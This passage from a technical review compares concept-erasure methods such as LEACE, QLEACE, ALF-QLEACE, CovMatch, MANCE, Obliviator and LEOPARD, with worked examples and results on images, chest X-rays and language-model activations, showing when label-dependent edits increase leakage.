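The table doesn't show this change in loss during training for Swin. Its description length is 9.08 after QLEACE, close to the 9.00 after LEACE, because the long period of high loss offset the low loss at the end. The final loss matters more to a data owner worried about attackers, since an attacker can train for as long as necessary. Stopping an audit after ten epochs would have made QLEACE look like the better eraser.

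Erasure can backfire with MLPs as well as with large modern networks. It did so for every MLP with two or three layers on CIFARNet, but not for MLPs on CIFAR-10. Whether a network uses the added information therefore depends on the dataset as well as the architecture. This may be why Cai and colleagues saw no backfiring when they tested QLEACE on image features with an MLP.

Gradient-based erasure never backfired in these experiments. On the scaled images, it slowed every network more than LEACE did, but it slowed the MLP less than QLEACE did. Quirke and Belrose suggest that some covariance differences may have survived the optimisation. The lack of backfiring is only an empirical result. Because the objective depends on the labels, the method might still add label information on another dataset.

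LEACE was the most consistent method. It raised both the description length and the final loss across networks and datasets, and its effect persisted in networks wider than about 1,000 neurons. Quirke and Belrose recommend it for making a feature harder to learn, and urge caution with all their quadratic methods.

### Chest radiographs

A label-dependent edit can also increase leakage when it leaves the covariances unchanged. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) regress every coordinate of vectors computed from chest X-rays on protected features such as age, sex and race, and keep only the residual. For a single yes-or-no attribute, this again amounts to subtracting the class means. The method repeats the regression on each new batch, so it requires the protected features for new X-rays too.

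In the tests, the AUROC of a linear classifier predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. However, the tests covered only linear and logistic models, and the LEACE theorem already guarantees that such models fail when the class means are equal.

He and colleagues tried the method on their chest X-ray vectors, again with the chest tube as the attribute to hide. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. To measure what the vector reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals, they gave the attacker the true diagnosis and measured how well it detected tubes among X-rays with the same diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC of an MLP for vectors from three image models.

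| Image model | Original | LEACE | Means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.946 |

Subtracting the means made the tube easier to detect in all three cases. The 95% intervals for the increases exclude zero, but this was an exploratory analysis of one dataset, in which only 34 X-rays per test fold showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

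The cause differs from that in the three-point example. Suppose that a tube shifts the vector by $g$, whatever the diagnosis, and a collapsed lung shifts it by $m$, whether or not there is a tube. Because most patients with tubes also have a collapsed lung, the difference between the overall means of the two tube classes is

$$\delta=g+0.77\,m ,$$

where 0.77 is the difference between 88% and 11%. The method shifts the X-rays with a tube by $-\delta$ relative to the others. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the original difference was $g$, so the new one is

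$$g-\delta=-0.77\,m .$$

The edit removes the difference due to the tube and adds most of the difference due to the diagnosis, with its sign reversed. If the vectors represent the diagnosis more strongly than the tube, as one might expect of models trained on medical images, the edit increases the difference between images with and without a tube. A coordinate that was unrelated to tubes will now help detect them if it depends on the diagnosis.

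In the three-point example, the label can still be recovered from the exact values, but only with a flexible probe. It could not have been recovered if the classes had been Gaussian. The X-ray problem can occur even when the vectors are Gaussian within every combination of tube and diagnosis. The new difference there is between means, so a linear classifier that is given the diagnosis can use it. This difference arises only when the label is associated with something else that the vectors represent.

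LEACE can't raise leakage in this way, because it applies the same map to every vector, whatever the diagnosis. But QLEACE subtracts the same class means before it rescales, so it too can reveal the tube within a diagnosis, in addition to any trace left by its separate matrices. When the attribute to hide is strongly associated with the task, He and colleagues advise against subtracting the overall mean difference.

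## Removing covariance differences with one map for all classes

QLEACE and mean subtraction can reveal the label because they treat each class differently. An eraser that applies one map to every activation avoids this problem. But if the map is affine, it generally has to delete part of the activation to equalise the class covariances.

### How much one map has to delete

A label-free map can't add label information, because its output depends only on the activation. This is true of any such map, linear or not, even if it is badly fitted, at least on data not used to fit it.

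*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that if there are finitely many possible activations, the output of perfect erasure can share at most $H(X\mid Z)$ with the original. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely activations, half in each of two classes. An activation then carries 10 bits, and at most 9 can survive. A map that pairs each activation in one class with one in the other, and sends both to the same output, keeps all 9 and removes the label completely. So in principle, perfect erasure need not lose much information beyond the label, although a map like this would usually be highly nonlinear.

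Applying one affine map $x\mapsto Ax+b$ to all classes turns the covariance difference $D=\Sigma_2-\Sigma_1$ into $ADA^\top$. If $A$ is invertible, this is zero only if $D$ was already zero, so $A$ has to collapse some directions to remove a nonzero difference.

The number of directions the map must delete depends on the signs of $D$'s eigenvalues. Let $p$ of them be positive, meaning that class 2 varies more along those eigenvectors, and let $q$ be negative. Every score $w^\top x$ that the map keeps must have the same variance in both classes, so $w^\top Dw=0$. If the map kept more than $d-p$ dimensions, they would include some combination of the $p$ positive eigenvectors, and class 2 varies more along any such combination. The same argument applies to $q$, so the map must delete at least $\max(p,q)$ directions.

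That many deletions are also enough, because an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue can be combined with one with a negative eigenvalue so that their differences cancel. In the softer XOR pattern, class 2 varies more than class 1 along one diagonal and less along the other, but each original coordinate has variance 1 in both classes. Deleting one coordinate therefore equalises the variances, whereas deleting both diagonals would leave nothing.

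LEACE leaves 767 directions of a 768-coordinate activation. If the class covariances differ along all of them, as sample covariances almost always do, making them exactly equal with an affine map requires deleting at least 384 more. If one class varies more in every direction, as in the running example, the only affine map that works sends every activation to the same point. A nonlinear map can do better in that example. Replacing each value with its sign gives $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability in both classes, which removes all the label information but keeps one bit about the activation.

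Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. They wanted a linear projection after which no function could predict a person's demographic group, but showed that one may not exist for a given number of retained dimensions. Their main method only equalises group means, and a variant equalises group covariances as a partial defence against nonlinear predictors.

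### ALF-QLEACE

Quirke and Belrose accept an approximate solution in ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE), which deletes a chosen number of directions one at a time:

1. Apply LEACE.
2. For each class, compute $\Sigma_k-\bar\Sigma$, where $\bar\Sigma$ is the average of the class covariances.
3. Among all classes, find the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.
4. Project every activation onto the space at right angles to that eigenvector.
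5. Recompute the covariances and return to step 2.

Projecting can't increase the largest difference in any class, so a step that reduces it for one class never increases it for another. With a binary label, both class differences are multiples of $D$, and the procedure deletes $D$'s eigenvectors in order of absolute eigenvalue.

The table gives the description lengths for CIFAR-10 images with every pixel scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A higher value again means slower learning.

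| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 |

The extra deletions slowed the MLP and LeNet only a little more than LEACE had. ConvNeXt learned faster after them than from the unedited images. Swin's result varied by 1.20 between runs, too much to interpret. On unscaled images, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though its first step is LEACE.

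This is consistent with the limit on label information. The description length measures how quickly a network learns to use the information, and removing something unhelpful can speed up that learning. Quirke and Belrose suggest that this happened here. The deleted directions tend to have the most variance, so deleting them partly evens out the data's covariance, which may help training much as data augmentation does.

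They tested the idea by scaling the pixels before erasure and called the result ambiguous. Scaling made the MLP learn more slowly after ALF-QLEACE than after LEACE, as expected, but ConvNeXt still learned faster after ALF-QLEACE. The test is also incomplete because neighbouring pixels remain correlated after scaling, so a direction such as overall brightness still has far more variance than most others. A better control would delete the same number of high-variance directions, chosen without using the labels.

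### CovMatch

CovMatch, the two-direction edit from *MANCE*, is a simpler method for binary labels. After LEACE, it projects out the two eigenvectors of $D$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues, along with any remaining mean difference. Together, LEACE and CovMatch remove at most three directions from activations with up to 5,376 coordinates. Fitting and applying both methods took about seven seconds in the paper's timing test.

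The paper justifies deleting only two eigenvectors by arguing that a binary concept has two axes of unequal variance and that later eigenvectors are noise. But even with a binary label, the covariances can differ along every direction. The claim that deleting more eigenvectors did not reduce leakage further is also unsupported, because every result in the cited table uses two.

### Absolute and relative differences

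ALF-QLEACE and CovMatch rank directions by the absolute difference in variance, although the label information depends on the ratio. Ranking by the ratio can give a completely different order. Suppose two independent coordinates have the following variances in two equally common Gaussian classes.

| | Coordinate A | Coordinate B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in class 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Variance in class 2 | 104 | 0.04 |
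| Absolute difference | 4 | 0.03 |
| Covariance part (nats) | 0.0001 | 0.112 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 50.5% | 66% |
| Mean squared change if deleted | 102 | 0.025 |

Both methods would delete coordinate A first, although B contributes more than a thousand times as much to the Gaussian estimate and deleting B changes the activations far less. The difference in A might also be sampling noise, because with 3,600 examples per class, two sample variances typically differ by about 3.3 when both true variances are 100.

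This could matter in practice because CovMatch can make only two deletions. In the language-model layers where one or two principal components hold most of the variance, a modest relative difference along those components could use up both deletions and leave hundreds of more informative directions in place.

The alternative method ranks directions by their contribution to the covariance part. It whitens with the pooled covariance $\Sigma_W$ (inside the subspace that LEACE leaves), finds the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the whitened class covariances, and applies the earlier per-direction formula to each eigenvector.

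To delete direction $i$, set $v_i=\Sigma_W^{-1/2}u_i$ and apply

$$x' = x-\Sigma_W v_i v_i^\top(x-\mu).$$

This map makes the score $v_i^\top x$ constant and leaves the scores along the other $v_j$ unchanged, so the covariance part falls by exactly the contribution of direction $i$. If the class means already agree, the map makes this score constant with the smallest mean squared change of any affine map, for the same reason that LEACE whitens before it projects.

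Ranking by relative difference can pick out sampling noise, because whitening magnifies noise in directions with little variance. In the limited-data calculations, two identical classes can produce a variance ratio of about 4.2 in 768 dimensions by chance, as large as coordinate B's. One would need to reduce the dimension first and check the chosen directions on separate data. A small variance also doesn't prove that a direction is unimportant to the network, since later layers can amplify it.

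Common spatial patterns, a method for analysing brain signals, ranks directions by relative variance and keeps the most informative ones. An eraser could delete those directions instead, but neither ALF-QLEACE nor CovMatch does this.

### Leakage in 13 language models

The largest test of CovMatch is in *MANCE*, from July 2026. It uses middle-layer activations from 13 language models in the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. The three binary concepts are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a short biography, and whether a response is safe. Each of the 39 pairs of model and concept has 7,200 training and 2,400 test examples. A newly trained MLP with 128 hidden units measures the leakage.

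Each setting also has a control concept that erasure should preserve. The controls are the preferred answer for sycophancy, profession for gender, and helpfulness for safety. The table gives averages over the 13 models, in percentage points.

| Concept | Leakage after LEACE | Leakage after LEACE and CovMatch | Control accuracy change after LEACE | Control accuracy change after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
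| Sycophancy | 13.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Gender | 20.4 | 14.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Safety | 22.2 | 11.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Over all three concepts, leakage averaged 18 to 19 points after LEACE alone and 9 to 10 points when CovMatch was added, depending on how much damage to the control concept the comparison allows. The effect of CovMatch varied widely between models. For the safety concept, it reduced leakage to below two points in six of the 13 models, but only from 32.7 points to 31.0 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 31.5 to 30.0 in Mistral-7B.

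The damage limits also affect which settings enter the average. If control accuracy may fall by at most one point, LEACE qualifies in 38 of the 39 settings, but LEACE with CovMatch qualifies in only 30. The 9.6-point average reported for CovMatch at that limit therefore excludes nine settings in which it lowered control accuracy by more than one point.

Some of these measurements don't accurately reflect how much label information was left. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe was at chance after LEACE but 6.7 points above chance after CovMatch, and control accuracy fell by 8.7 points. CovMatch is label-free, so it can't have added the information, and the probe must have missed it after LEACE. Training lasted at most 200 steps, and directions with very large variance can slow training, so deleting two of them may have helped the probe, much as ALF-QLEACE seems to have helped ConvNeXt.

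The result for sycophancy is doubtful for a similar reason. In Mistral-7B, LEACE left 37.0 points and CovMatch appeared to remove all of them. But the paper also tested a gradient-based edit, which it describes as starting from the output of LEACE and CovMatch. After that edit, the probe was at least 36.7 points above chance. A label-free edit couldn't have restored the information, so either the edit started from something else or the probe failed to detect the concept after CovMatch.

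CovMatch did less for images. In the paper's tests on CelebA, with activations from the image model CLIP, average leakage over 40 attributes fell only from 6.4 to 5.1 points. Leakage about whether the person is male was 37.3 points after LEACE and 37.7 after CovMatch. With 1,200 training images and 768 coordinates, the eigenvectors of $D$ are hard to estimate. The averages are low partly because some attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so always guessing "no" is accurate and a probe has little room to improve on it.

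### What two deletions can't tell us

The 14.8 points left for gender could come from further covariance differences, higher moments, or both, and a probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. If an activation has ten independent coordinates like the one in the running example, the best classifier is right 93% of the time. After CovMatch deletes two of them, the best classifier is still right 91% of the time, entirely because of covariance. If the activation instead contained the three-bit parity pattern among many unrelated coordinates, $D$ would be zero apart from sampling noise. CovMatch would probably delete two irrelevant directions, and an MLP could still predict the label from third moments.

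*MANCE* says its next stage targets the nonlinear structure that remains after LEACE and CovMatch have removed all the label information in the means and covariances. Its measurements don't establish that they removed all of it from the covariances.

A fall in leakage also does not prove that the lost leakage came from covariance. Iterative nullspace projection does not use covariances, yet it reduced measured leakage for sycophancy in Mistral-7B to 0.3 points.

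One could separate the possibilities by rerunning the earlier held-out procedure after CovMatch and comparing a quadratic probe with an MLP on the same directions.

### Following a probe's gradient

The iterative stage that gives *MANCE* its name (manifold-aware concept erasure) doesn't target any particular moment. It trains a probe, moves the activations so that the probe does worse, and repeats this for 60 rounds:

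1. Train an MLP to predict the label from the current activations. The method retrains it from scratch every eight rounds.
2. For each activation, compute the gradient of the MLP's output, which is the direction that changes its prediction fastest.
3. Find the nearest neighbours of the activation among the original, unedited activations, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
4. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
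5. Move the activation along the result, by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

Steps 3 to 5 are meant to keep the edited activations close to ones the model produces naturally, in the hope of preserving other concepts. The eraser can edit new activations without labels, but it has to store the original activations to find neighbours.

The table compares average leakage for two limits on the loss of control accuracy. The number in brackets is how many of the 39 settings are within the limit.

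| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| Iterative stage alone | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
| LEACE and iterative stage | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) |
| All three | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

Most of the improvement comes from the iterative stage. Adding CovMatch to LEACE and the iterative stage helped slightly under the looser limit, but under the stricter one it did not help and took five settings over the limit.

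In the version without the neighbour constraint, leakage was 5.7 points under the stricter limit and 9.8 under the looser one, and far fewer settings qualified. The paper attributes the difference to the constraint. But that version also used one step size for all activations instead of a separate limit for each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect.

The reported near-zero leakage is probably too low. For each setting, the paper reports the round in which test accuracy is closest to chance, which favours a method with 60 rounds to choose from. The MLP that measures leakage is also weaker than the one inside the eraser, with 128 hidden units against 512 and 200 training steps against 800. An attacker could easily train a stronger model than either.

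### Matching whole distributions

Kernel methods compare the classes without training a probe. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two activations are. For two classes, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

$$\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from class 1 and $y$ and $y'$ from class 2. It is large when members of the same class resemble each other more than members of different classes. With $k(x,y)=x^\top y$, it is the squared distance between the class means, the quantity that LEACE makes zero. With $k(x,y)=(1+x^\top y)^2$, it is zero only if the covariances agree as well. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

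Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a related measure of dependence between activation and label, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Obliviator trains a neural network to transform the activations so that, by this measure, the output depends less on the label but still depends strongly on the original activation and, if available, a task label such as profession. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the output that retain useful information but are uncorrelated with the label, and feeds them into the next round.

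Earlier kernel methods mapped the activations into a richer feature space and applied linear erasure there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops only attackers that are linear in that space, and would guarantee independence only if the features were roughly Gaussian. Obliviator instead tests its output against a further nonlinear transformation.

Obliviator was tested on biographies and on tweets in two dialects of American English. The reported accuracy is that of the best of several nonlinear attackers. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to chance on every dataset. In the two main comparisons on BERT, the best competing method left it 8 to 14 points above chance. The competing methods did not include LEACE or QLEACE. Erasure reduced task accuracy less when Obliviator could use the task labels, and more when the concept and the task were strongly associated in the training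 sample.

Obliviator did worse in *MANCE*, where it did not bring gender prediction to chance in any of the 13 models when control accuracy could fall by at most five points. The two results are compatible because Akbari and colleagues let the erasure continue until the attacker was near chance, however much task performance fell. The size of the gap is less certain, because one table in *MANCE* has Obliviator within the one-point limit in all 39 settings, with 4.3 points of leakage, while another has it within the limit in only 13, with no leakage. Obliviator's output can also have a different number of coordinates from the original activation, so one can't always put it back into the model.

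Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, return to deleting directions, but choose them with the MMD. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and minimises the MMD between the classes. It worked better when they applied a version of LEACE first, because reducing the MMD doesn't by itself make the means match exactly.

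On BERT activations of biographies, a probe could predict gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure, where a constant guess would score 53.5%.

| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (original) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150, after LEACE | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50, after LEACE | 54.1% | 54.1% |

LEOPARD had to delete 618 dimensions to bring gender accuracy within about 2.5 points of chance, and profession accuracy fell by 14.5 points. On tweets, with only 15 dimensions left, the probe still predicted dialect with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. These results fit the earlier argument that equalising even the covariances can require deleting half the directions, and they make it less likely that two deletions would be enough.

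Like an absolute ranking, LEOPARD is insensitive to class differences in low-variance coordinates. Its Gaussian kernels depend on the distance between activations, with widths from one eighth of the typical distance to twice that distance. If the typical distance is 10, a gap of 0.2 along one coordinate changes even the narrowest kernel by only about 1%. A coordinate with variance 0.01 in one class and 0.04 in the other would therefore barely affect the MMD, although an attacker could use it alone to guess the class correctly 66% of the time.
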